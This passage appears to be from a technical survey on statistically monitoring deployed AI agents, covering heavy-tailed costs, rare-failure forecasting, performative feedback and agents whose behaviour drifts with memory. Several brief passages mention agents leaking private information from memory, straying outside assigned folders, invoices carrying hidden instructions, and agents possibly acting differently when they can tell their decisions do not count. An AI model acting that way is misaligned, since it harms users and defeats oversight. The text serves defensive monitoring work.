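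Teams also tend to monitor many quantities at once. If they run twenty e-processes, each with a threshold of 20, the probability of at least one false alarm could be as high as 100%. Averaging the e-processes and keeping the threshold at 20 restores the 5% limit, regardless of how the quantities depend on one another. If only one quantity changes, the wealth of its e-process has to reach about 400 to raise an alarm, which in the email example takes 224 runs instead of 112.

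Guarantees about detection delay are harder to keep than those about false alarms. When Shin and colleagues analyse delay, they generally assume that the data after the change are independent of the data before it. But an environment that responds to the monitor could keep the email agent's failure rate at 3.5%. At that rate, the sceptic betting on 6% slowly loses money, and an alarm may never come.

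## Heavy-tailed data: an extreme event or a changed environment?

The monitors in the previous section mostly track whether a run failed, or a loss with a known upper limit. Teams also want to track each run's cost, its duration and the money lost through its mistakes, which have no natural limit. These quantities are often heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are common enough to dominate the average. If one of the invoice agent's runs costs 300 times as much as usual, the environment may have changed, or this may be one of the rare expensive runs that occur even when it hasn't.

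### Heavy tails in agent records

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The median session cost $0.61, but the average was $9.70, and the most expensive 1% cost at least $178 each. Tool calls lasting more than a minute made up 4% of calls but 85% of total tool time.

One cause is that an agent rereads its accumulated context at every step. This rereading accounted for 59.5% of the cost. If each step adds the same amount of text, the total reread grows with the square of the number of steps, so a run with ten times as many steps costs about 100 times as much. Squaring also makes a tail heavier. If the probability of more than n steps falls as n⁻³, the probability of a cost above c falls only as c⁻¹·⁵. The cost then has infinite variance even though the number of steps has finite variance. Agents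 limit this growth by summarising their context when it gets too long, which happened in about a tenth of the sessions.

An agent's costs also vary by chance. According to *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), exploration and repair occasionally lead an agent into an expensive branch of a task that it usually completes cheaply. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) ran agents four times on each coding problem in a set and found that the most expensive runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Costs also varied most between runs on the most expensive problems. Financial losses can grow in a similar way, because an agent that saves the wrong bank account for a supplier may repeat the mistake with every later payment.

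The exact shape of a tail is much harder to establish. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost is normally distributed and the variance is finite, fits Zhu and colleagues' figures fairly well. If we match it to their median and mean, it predicts that 1% of sessions cost more than $145. But the costs at the 90th and 99th percentiles, $13.40 and $178, also fit a power law with an exponent of about 0.9, for which even the mean would be infinite. *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) compared such shapes for how often agents access each item in their memory. In all three runs, a power law with a cutoff fitted better than a log-normal distribution.

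### How averages and standard deviations mislead

Suppose the cost of an invoice run in euros follows a Pareto distribution with minimum 1:

P(X > x) = x^(−α)

A lower tail exponent α means a heavier tail. The mean is α/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and the variance is infinite if α is 2 or less.

| | α = 1.5 | α = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost | €1.59 | €1.70 |
| Mean cost | €3.00 | €4.33 |
| Runs above €100 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 in 1,000 |
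| Runs above €1,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 7,900 |

If the exponent falls from 1.5 to 1.3, ordinary runs hardly change, but runs above €1,000 become four times as frequent. One such run is still weak evidence of a change, because at 500 runs a week the probability of at least one in a year is 56% even if the exponent is still 1.5. Three in one month would be strong evidence, since the probability of that is about 1 in 20,000 if the exponent is still 1.5 and the runs are independent. The evidence would be much weaker if a single outage affected all three.

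A common monitoring rule raises an alarm when the weekly average is more than three standard errors above its reference value. If the data were normally distributed, this rule would cause a false alarm about once every 14 years. Suppose the 500 runs of the reference week have a mean of €3 and a standard deviation of €5, which is typical for α = 1.5. The alarm threshold is then €3.67. A single run above about €340 can push the weekly average past that threshold, and a run that large occurs about every 12 weeks.

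The team can also make the opposite error. If the reference week includes one run of €1,000, the week's mean is €5 and its standard deviation is €45, which puts the threshold at €11. The team will then almost certainly miss the rise in the mean to €4.33.

Estimating the standard deviation from the new data doesn't solve the problem. A t-test divides the difference in means by its estimated standard error, and one extremely costly run increases both by nearly the same amount. As the cost of that run grows, the t-statistic approaches 1, which is below the usual thresholds, so a run that costs a million euros may not raise an alarm.

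A spending limit of €10,000 per run would make the variance finite, but the true standard deviation would be about €20, four times the value measured in the reference week. The measured value was low because the runs responsible for most of the variance rarely appear in a sample that small. Without a limit, and with α = 1.5, halving the typical error of the average takes eight times as many runs, instead of the usual four.

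### Models that expect extreme values

If the costs really follow a Pareto distribution, their logarithms are well behaved. The logarithm of x follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, and each run multiplies the likelihood ratio for α = 1.3 against α = 1.5 by

(1.3/1.5) × x^0.2

A €1 run multiplies the evidence by 0.87, a €100 run by 2.2 and a €10,000 run by 5.5. Extreme runs still count for more than ordinary ones, but no plausible run can trigger an alarm on its own. After the change, the logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of 0.0107 per run, so the evidence takes roughly 280 runs to reach the alarm threshold of 20. The product of these multipliers is an e-process, so the team can check it after every run.

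This speed depends on the Pareto form. If the provider raises all prices by 20% and the exponent stays at 1.5, the test will reach its threshold after about 110 runs, and the team may wrongly conclude that the tail has become heavier. If instead a new fault makes one run in 500 cost €1,000 and leaves the others unchanged, the mean rises to €5, which is worse than the change the team was looking for. But the evidence shrinks on average, so the test will usually miss the fault.

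Prediction errors and other quantities that can be positive or negative need a different model. Analysts often replace the normal distribution with Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails. Consider a test for a shift in the centre from 0 to 1. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an observation of 3 multiplies the evidence for a shift by 12, and an observation of 100 multiplies it by e^99.5, enough to trigger any alarm. Under a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the multipliers are 2.9 and 1.04. The second is close to 1 because a value of 100 is almost as likely before the shift as after it, so observing one provides almost no evidence of a shift.

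### Clipping and robust averages

Clipping replaces every value above a cap with the cap. The capped values have a known upper limit, so the bounded-loss methods from the previous section apply to them, but those methods then monitor the mean of the capped values instead of the true mean.

Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy (2023), in *Online Heavy-tailed Change-point detection*, clip the influence of each observation on a running estimate of the mean:

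θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + ηₜ × clip(xₜ − θₜ₋₁, λ)

The clip function limits the difference to λ in either direction, and the step size ηₜ shrinks over time. An observation can therefore move the estimate by at most ηₜλ, however extreme it is. The detector compares the estimates before and after every possible time of change. If they differ by more than their error bounds allow, it raises an alarm and restarts.

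The method assumes independent observations, a known upper bound on their variance and a known range for their mean. Under these conditions, it keeps the expected share of false alarms among all alarms below a chosen limit. The Pareto costs above violate the variance condition, so the team would have to apply the detector to capped costs or to the logarithms of the costs.

Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy tested their detector on Pareto data with an exponent of 2.01, just high enough for a finite variance. The mean changed three times in 1,600 observations. They scored each detector by summing, over all observations, the gap between the number of changes it had reported and the true number so far, so lower is better. For shifts of one standard deviation, their detector scored 296, while one designed for lighter tails scored 19,913 because it raised so many false alarms. But on normal data,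 the detector for lighter tails scored 64 and theirs scored 274, which correspond to average delays of about 21 and 91 observations. The experiments used smaller constants than their proof requires, so its guarantee doesn't cover the reported detection speeds.

Robust averages also reduce the influence of extreme values. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values. The median-of-means method divides 500 runs into, say, 20 groups of 25, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. One extreme run distorts only one group's average. For costs with a long right tail, this median is usually below the true mean, so the team should use the same group size for the reference data and the new data.

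### Limits on detection delay

Some records may also be wrong, for instance because of a logging error. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows a share of up to ε of the records to be arbitrary. The rest must have a finite moment of order v ≥ 2, and a higher v means a lighter tail. The table shows how the best achievable delay depends on the size κ of the shift in the mean, relative to the spread of the data. The thresholds and delays omit constant and logarithmic factors, and they hold only if the period before the change is long enough for comparison.

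| Size of the shift | With v = 2 and ε = 1% | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| κ below ε^(1−1/v) | below 0.1 | no method can guarantee detection |
| κ from there to 1 | 0.1 to 1 | proportional to 1/κ² |
| κ from 1 to ε^(−1/v) | 1 to 10 | proportional to 1/(v log κ) |
| κ above ε^(−1/v) | above 10 | proportional to 1/log(1/ε), whatever κ is |

Shifts in the first row are undetectable because the bad records could cancel them out exactly. In the last row, even a huge shift takes several observations to detect, because the first few extreme values might be bad records.

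Tang and colleagues propose a detector that comes close to these limits. It compares the oldest records with the newest, using medians for short periods and a robust mean for longer ones. Its users must supply ε and a description of the tail. In simulations with 10% bad records and a tail just light enough for a finite variance, the detector raised alarms for shifts of up to 0.01 standard deviations no more often than when nothing had shifted. The delay for larger shifts fell as predicted and then levelled off. The theory requires a finite variance, so it doesn't cover the Pareto example either.

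### The cost of robustness

Discounting extreme values can also hide a dangerous change. The table shows, for three different caps, how many runs the team has to average before the change in the capped mean is three times its standard error, calculated from the variance before the change. It covers the two changes described earlier: a fall in the exponent from 1.5 to 1.3, and a fault that makes one run in 500 cost €1,000.

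| Cap | Exponent falls to 1.3 | One run in 500 costs €1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| €10 | 420 runs | 156,000 runs |
| €100 | 540 runs | 6,900 runs |
| €1,000 | 1,080 runs | 260 runs |

The lowest cap is best for detecting the change in the exponent, which also makes moderately expensive runs more common. But it is nearly useless for detecting the fault, because a €1,000 run counts no more than a €10 run. (The 260 runs in the last row are optimistic, as the first faulty run takes 500 runs on average to appear.)

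The same applies to Tang and colleagues' bad records. In a factory, a reading of 10,000 degrees is probably a broken sensor. A €4 million payment in an agent's log may be a logging error, or the first sign that someone has found a way to manipulate the agent. A statistical method can't distinguish the two from the number alone. A team can use a robust monitor for gradual changes and separately send every run above a fixed limit to a person. With a limit of €100, that person would receive one run every two weeks if the environment hadn't changed.

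### Modelling only the extremes

Peaks-over-threshold methods come from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other rare values. They ignore ordinary runs and model only the amount y by which a value exceeds a high threshold u. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives the standard result that, for a wide range of distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

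P(excess ≤ y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ is the scale and ξ the shape. The tail is heavy if ξ is positive, exponential if it is zero, and bounded if it is negative. For the Pareto costs, ξ is 1/α, so it rises from 0.67 to 0.77 when α falls to 1.3. The average excess is finite only if ξ is below 1. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), which applies the method to an agent's losses, describes the difficulty of choosing the threshold u. A low threshold leaves more data but may include runs that don't follow the formula, while a high one leaves very little.

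By the formula Zhou uses, detecting this change with 80% power by estimating the tail's shape requires about 4,400 exceedances before the change and another 4,400 after it. If the threshold is the 95th percentile, each period needs about 88,000 runs, which takes more than three years at 500 runs a week. The likelihood-ratio test needed only 280 runs because it used every run and was given both exponents in advance. Counting the runs above €100 is a compromise. An e-process that tests a rate of 1 in 1,000 against 2.5 in 1,000 needs about 3,700 runs, and its false alarm guarantee requires only the old rate, not the shape of the tail.

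Zhou compared the toxicity of texts written by four language models and found three ways to get a false result:

- **Too few data.** With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise ξ by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.
- **A score with an upper limit.** The toxicity scores could not exceed 1, and many bunched just below it. This made the tails look very heavy, with ξ around 0.9 to 1.2. After a transformation that removed the limit, ξ was close to zero or negative.
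- **A lucky threshold.** Two models appeared to differ at one of five thresholds, but the estimates changed too much between neighbouring thresholds for the result to be credible.

A standard test of fit did not reveal the sample-size problem. Zhou recommends choosing the sample size in advance and reporting the estimate over a range of thresholds. An agent's failure scores often come from a grader with a fixed scale, so the second problem could easily arise with these scores too.

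### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some failures are too rare to appear in any assessment of realistic size or in replays of recorded traffic. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million runs.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from near misses instead. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, which may be far too small to appear in a single answer. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

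log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line gives the score that one prompt in n will exceed, for n much larger than the test set. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it falls by the same factor, two-thirds, with every tenfold increase in n. The forecast p is therefore about 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

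Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts that asked Claude models for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the data. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts were far off.

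They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The forecast therefore covers a larger number of prompts but not a distribution shift. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on toxic prompts from real users, taking p to be the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

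They say this can happen because the scores have a heavier tail than the straight line assumes, or because the test set lacks a rare kind of input. If one invoice in 5,000 contains hidden instructions to the agent, a test set of 1,000 invoices has an 82% chance of containing none. Better curve fitting can't help if the common invoices carry no information about how the agent handles the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead train the model so that its highest risk scores follow the line, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tasks. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a median factor of 3.3.

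Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by making failures more common in the test and then correcting for it. If handwritten invoices make up 1% of the inbox but 50% of the test, each failure on one counts as a fiftieth of a failure. Kim and colleagues used this on school mathematics problems with varying names and numbers. Failures were highly concentrated, with one model making 82% of its errors on a problem about juggling balls when one fraction in it was 2/7. The method learned where the failures were, which cut the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights the answers, and it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

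In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of an extremely long answer from as few as 200 evaluations. They find the prompts that produce the longest answers, generate similar prompts, keep those that produce even longer answers, and repeat. They then multiply the shares kept at each stage to get the estimate. They warn against reading the results as failure rates in deployment, because their prompts come from an artificial distribution.

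All these estimates depend on the input distribution the team specified. If handwritten invoices grow from 1% to 6% of the inbox, the team can update the weight given to each kind of invoice without running new tests, provided the agent handles each kind as before. The team can't do this for a kind of invoice it never included.

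## Environments and agents that adapt

Updating the weights in this way assumes that the mix of invoices doesn't depend on the agent, as does the formula for the probability of a trajectory. The formula keeps the agent's factor, π, separate from the world's, so a team can swap one agent for another and keep the rest of the environment model. The assumption fails when people react to what the agent does. If the agent pays invoices below €500 without asking questions, some suppliers may start splitting their bills. The share of small invoices then rises because of π, and a model fitted before release won't predict the rise, even if it described the earlier invoices well.

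### Performativity

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They describe such effects with a distribution map D(θ), the distribution of the data that follow once a system with parameters θ is in use. The loss that matters is then the performative risk

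PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ is the loss on one record z. An ordinary assessment uses one fixed distribution in place of D(θ). Here θ appears twice, because a new system changes both the decisions and the records it has to decide about.

The feedback can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. A high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies as predicted. A high predicted risk of readmission can prompt a follow-up appointment that keeps the patient out of hospital. The mortality model therefore looks more accurate than the readmission model, although only the readmission model helped a patient.

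Accuracy is a poor guide to whether an agent's influence on people is benign. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate predictions are always achievable, however they influence the data, but shows that such predictions are often undesirable. A world model's prediction error may be small partly because the agent has pushed people into predictable behaviour.

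In the basic distribution map, the environment reacts to each system as if it were the first one deployed, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Real fraudsters remember how last year's agent worked, so redeploying that agent wouldn't restore last year's mix of emails. Extended versions of the framework allow for such memory, but they need a more complicated map.

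### When refitting settles down and when it cycles

Suppose that 6% of invoices from new suppliers are fraudulent when nobody screens them. Each month the team estimates the fraud rate θ from the previous month's invoices, and the agent checks invoices more or less thoroughly in proportion to θ. Fraudsters notice the checks, and each percentage point of θ reduces the fraud rate by b percentage points. The next estimate is therefore

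θₜ₊₁ = 6 − bθₜ

In the last row of the table, the feedback is self-fulfilling. Only 2% of invoices would be suspect without checks, but the checks delay payment, so some honest suppliers send their invoices again, and the duplicates are recorded as attempted fraud. Each percentage point of θ adds half a percentage point to the share of suspect invoices.

| Estimated rate in month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
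|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak deterrence (b = 0.5) | 6% | 3% | 4.5% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Strong deterrence (b = 1) | 6% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Self-fulfilling checks | 2% | 3% | 3.5% | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

With weak deterrence, the estimate settles at 4%. Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point, because refitting the system on the data its deployment produces leaves it unchanged. With strong deterrence, a stable point exists at 3%, but refitting never reaches it, because the team relaxes its checks whenever fraud falls, and fraud then rises again. A drift detector would correctly raise an alarm every month, and each refit made in response would cause the next alarm.

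Perdomo and colleagues prove a condition under which refitting converges. Let s be the sensitivity of the map, the furthest that D(θ) can move per unit of change in θ. Let β be the maximum rate at which the loss's gradient can change, and let γ be the loss's minimum curvature. Each refit then multiplies the distance between two starting points by at most sβ/γ, so refitting converges to a unique stable point if s < γ/β. For squared error β equals γ, and in the fraud example s is b, so the condition is b < 1. They also give a case with no stable point. In the fraud example, this would be a gang that stops completely once θ reaches 3% and otherwise continues at full strength.

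Moving only halfway towards each new estimate would stop the cycle in the table, since the average of 6% and 0% is 3%. This doesn't work in every environment, and Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for gradual updates requires an even less sensitive environment than their guarantee for full refits.

A stable system is not necessarily the best one either. If weak deterrence stays linear, an estimate of 12% leads to enough checks to stop all fraud. That estimate is then 12 points too high, but the mean squared error per invoice falls from 0.038 at the stable point to 0.014 because uniform outcomes are easier to predict. This calculation ignores the cost of the checks. A team can confirm from its own records that its system is stable. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, showing that it is optimal would require knowing what outcomes every alternative would induce.

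### Drift from outside and drift from the agent

Suppose fraud falls by half in the spring. The police may have arrested a gang, or the agent's checks may have deterred fraudsters. The team can relax the checks if the arrests caused the drop, but fraud will return if the checks did. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls a change intrinsic drift if it has outside causes and performative drift if the deployed model causes it. The log may look identical in both cases, because the team sees the inbox only under the agent it deployed. An e-process can keep its false alarm guarantee when people adapt, but its alarm doesn't identify the cause of the change.

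Comparing cases that the agent treated differently doesn't solve the problem. Suppliers whose invoices the agent holds back may complain more often than suppliers it pays at once. The delay may have annoyed them, or the agent may hold back messy invoices, which tend to come from suppliers who complain anyway. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) explain in *Actions Have Consequences* that a good classifier makes this worse, because it is meant to sort cases into groups that are as different as possible.

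Their test, OPAB, breaks the link by assigning predictions at random:

1. For each case, toss a fair coin to decide between prediction 0 and prediction 1, whatever the case looks like.
2. Act on the prediction and record the outcome.
3. Compare the outcomes of the two groups with a standard test, such as the chi-squared test.

Any difference beyond chance must come from the predictions. The team can do this while it collects its first data, before it has trained or deployed a model. If the outcome occurs with probability p₀ after one prediction and p₁ after the other, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate that a test at the 5% level needs this many cases per group:

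N = 3.84 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²]

If 10% of suppliers complain when paid at once and 15% complain when payment is delayed, N is about 340. If the delay raises complaints only from 10% to 11%, N is about 7,200. These values are too low for a reliable test, because the formula sets the expected test statistic equal to the critical value, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. For 80% power the team needs roughly twice as many cases, which for the smaller effect is more than a year of the agent's entire inbox. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases a team can spare.

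Without a dataset built for the purpose, the case study used records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had randomly placed recommended items on the left, in the centre or on the right. Position stood in for the prediction and clicks for the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks for men (p = 0.014) but not for women (p = 0.87). The effect for men was tiny, and the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records. With samples of 1,000 records, the test detected it 23% of the time when clicks and non-clicks were equal in number, compared with 5% in the unbalanced data, where clicks were rare. The case study shows that the test works on real records, though an item's position on a page is a loose substitute for a prediction about a person.

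OPAB assumes that the effect is similar for all cases. If delays make large suppliers complain more and small ones less, the two effects can cancel out. OPAB also measures only how a prediction affects the case it concerns. Fraudsters react to the agent's general policy, and the test can't detect that reaction because both groups in the experiment come from the same population of fraudsters.

### A test for changes in what arrives next

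CheckerBoard, the earlier method by Gower-Winter and colleagues, addresses this by varying the predictions over time. It divides one feature, such as the invoice amount, into bands and labels alternate bands "fraud" and "honest", regardless of content. After each trial of, say, 1,000 records, it swaps the labels. It compares the mix of records at the start and end of each trial, and uses a rank test to check whether a kind of record grows more common when the labels are right than when they are wrong. An outside cause could produce the same pattern only if it switched in step with the trials.

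Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 records. For self-defeating loops, it detected performative drift in half of the streams at moderate strength and in all of them at ten times that strength. Sudden intrinsic drift had little effect on the results unless it occurred more than once per trial. The false detection rate, which they describe as low, ranged from 0% to 20%, although the test was set at the 1% level.

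ADWIN, an ordinary detector with an adjustable window, was better than CheckerBoard at detecting drift caused by a simple classifier, but it also responds to intrinsic drift and can't distinguish the two. DDM, another ordinary detector, looks for a rising error rate and detected nothing. A self-fulfilling loop doesn't always raise the error rate and can even lower it.

Two results limit the method's use for an invoice agent. CheckerBoard worked well on water quality and loan data with artificial feedback added, but it failed at every feedback strength on credit card data, where only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. It also became less sensitive when it shared the stream with a classifier that had already driven the environment to a stable state, because there was no longer any change to detect. A team would have to run CheckerBoard early and let it label some records wrongly on purpose.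 As with random probes, both possible actions would have to be harmless, such as two routine checks for a borderline invoice.

### Monitoring when the system changes its own outcomes

A team that knows its system influences outcomes still has to decide what to monitor. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) studied this choice for a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians see the prediction and may schedule a follow-up appointment. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would return without an appointment. If all 100 get an appointment and this prevents half of the returns, 30 patients come back. The warnings appear to be right 30% of the time, although 60% were right about what would have happened without an appointment.

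Feng and colleagues compared three criteria, each of which raises an alarm for a different reason:

- Predictions are correct too rarely on average, counting high-risk and low-risk predictions separately under each treatment.
- Predictions are correct too rarely within a chosen group of patients.
- Predicted risks are more extreme than the true risks in any group, meaning that the model is overconfident.

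They applied each criterion to data in which clinicians chose the treatment freely and to data in which treatment was assigned at random, with known probabilities that favoured the recommended treatment. This made six procedures. The first two criteria correct for the choice of treatment with the same kind of weighting as for selectively reviewed invoices. A seventh, naive procedure did not account for the model's influence. In each of twelve simulated settings, the risk of return rose suddenly after 500 patients. The settings differed in the size of the rise, the patients it affected and the treatment under which it occurred.

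The naive procedure was the fastest when the change affected all patients, but it had a head start because the apparent share of correct warnings had already dropped when the model went into use. In other settings it was among the slowest. Of the six corrected procedures, those that tested for overconfidence were consistently the most powerful.

Randomising the treatment sped up detection when the risk changed for patients with an appointment, but slowed it down when the risk changed for those without one. This was because clinicians who chose the treatment themselves sent more patients home without an appointment, which produced more data about that group. For the overconfidence criterion, randomised and ordinary clinical data worked about equally well. Feng and colleagues therefore consider that criterion with ordinary clinical data a reasonable choice for this model, since the hospital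 would not have to keep randomising treatment.

The choice assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the clinician's decision and the outcome, and no data can confirm this. An overconfidence alarm may also mean that the model was badly calibrated from the start. All twelve settings contained a real change, so the comparison measures the procedures' speed and power but not how often they raise false alarms.

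### Agents that change with experience

An agent can change even when its environment stays the same. A team can pin the language model's version so that the provider can't update it unnoticed, but an agent that keeps notes on past tasks will still differ in December from the agent the team assessed in June.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) show in *Remembering More, Risking More* how easily a team can misread such a change. They had an email agent with memory work through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, spanning 20 months as the company approached collapse. The agent's violations, such as leaks of private information, accumulated faster over time. But so did those of an agent without memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

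To isolate the effect of memory, they saved the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and gave each saved copy the same 40 requests, without letting the agent store anything new. They counted a violation as caused by memory only if the agent behaved safely without its memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something it had stored. In one case, the agent had processed two emails about severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 and stored them as a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000.

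The rate of such violations typically rose as the history grew, although nobody had tampered with the memory. On two artificial streams, designs that search widely through old records reached rates of about 30% to 50%, while one that favours recent records mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Shuffling the history left most of the trend intact, so the amount of stored content mattered more than its order. Among agents that work on a developer's computer and keep their memory in text files, violations also increased with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform. Al-Tawaha and colleagues warn against reading the rates as forecasts for deployment, because they selected some of the test requests for having caused trouble in a pilot run.

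They also trained a monitor that checks what the agent has retrieved from memory before it answers. The monitor detected at least 97% of the violations on both artificial streams, but about half of its alarms were false. That may be tolerable if an alarm only makes the agent answer without its memory.

An agent's habits can change too. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, used a cohort design from epidemiology, in which researchers follow a group of people for years and record what they do and what happens to them. They followed 106 agents, built on nine language models, through 20 data-analysis tasks each, and the agents could carry notes from one task to the next. The researchers recorded whether each agent checked the data, for example to see whether the units made sense, before deciding how to analyse them.

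Agents checked the data in 83% of the first ten tasks and in 68% of the last ten. The share of wrong or missing answers hardly changed, going from 31% to 29%. Yet agents that had checked more often in earlier tasks did better on the next one, with 18% lower odds of a wrong answer for each standard deviation increase in checking (95% confidence interval 2% to 33%). If checking causes the improvement, agents would have avoided about 7% of the wrong answers had they all checked as often as the top quarter did.

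The main problem is that all agents did the same tasks in the same order. The study therefore can't tell whether the habit of checking wore off, the later tasks gave less reason to check, or the agents' notes made some checks unnecessary. It also took place in an artificial computing environment and didn't assign checking at random, so some other property of careful agents could explain their better answers. Giving each agent the tasks in a different order would remove the ordering problem, as would Al-Tawaha and colleagues' method of giving fixed requests to saved copies of the agent.

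In a second cohort of 200 agents, the share of tasks in which agents opened files they didn't need fell from 32% in the first six tasks to 19% in the last twelve. The share in which they went outside their assigned folder stayed between 17% and 19%, even though agents that had opened unneeded files were more likely to go outside it. A team that monitored only the milder behaviour would have missed that the more serious one hadn't improved.

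### What past behaviour leaves open

An observer with a complete record of an unchanged agent's behaviour may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive how much an observer can infer from such a record under assumptions that favour prediction: the agent acts as if it had a causal world model, it always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under that model, and the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the old environment. The observer sees the situations, decisions and outcomes, but not the world model.

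In their medical example, an agent chooses between two treatments, and 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. The agent then moves to patients who take a second drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at that level. The table shows the success rates in the old records and under two world models that both reproduce those records exactly.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in the old records | 40% | 60% |
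| With the drug, according to one possible world model | 20% | 80% |
| With the drug, according to another | 80% | 40% |

The models' predictions differ because the records don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond at the new level. An agent with one model will choose B and an agent with the other will choose A, although their past behaviour is indistinguishable.

In this example, the observer knows exactly what the drug does. The central theorem covers an agent that learns that some part of its environment has changed, but not how. The observer then can't rule out any decision in any situation, whatever the old records contain. The advantage that the agent sees in treatment B over A could be anywhere on the scale from −1 to 1, whereas it lies between −0.4 and 0.8 when the drug's effect is known exactly.

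Data on the inputs in the new environment narrow the range, even without outcomes. If the new patients are older and 90% of them have the blood pressure level in question, the advantage of B is at least −0.55. That bound doesn't exclude either treatment, but in other cases such data can. Bellot and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a decision to be predictable, so a decision may be predictable even when the condition isn't met. Records from several old environments also help narrow the range. The range widens if the agent's world model is only approximately right or if the agent pursues something that merely correlates with the recorded objective, and both are likely for a real agent.

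The theorem means that a guarantee about agents' behaviour after a shift needs more than old logs. It doesn't imply that they behave erratically. Before the invoice agent takes over the Polish subsidiary's inbox, the team can easily and without risk collect a month of its invoices. It can also have the agent propose decisions that nobody carries out. These proposals show how the agent behaves in the new environment, provided it acts the same way when it can tell that its decisions don't count. The next section discusses that problem. Singh (2026) argues in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that when the environment includes an opponent who adapts, a one-time assessment can't bound what that opponent does afterwards, so observation must continue after release.

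## Finding the source of a mismatch: inputs, simulation, agent or grader

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes Deployment Simulation, OpenAI's method for forecasting a model's behaviour before release and checking the forecast afterwards. The new model writes replies in conversations that users had with the previous model, much as the invoice team could have its agent propose decisions for Polish invoices. The forecast is the rate of misbehaviour in these replies. If the rate after release is different, the inputs, the agent or the grader may have changed, or the simulation may have been unrealistic.

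### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the instructions of an AI grader for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often the grader finds it. This rate is the forecast.
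5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model.

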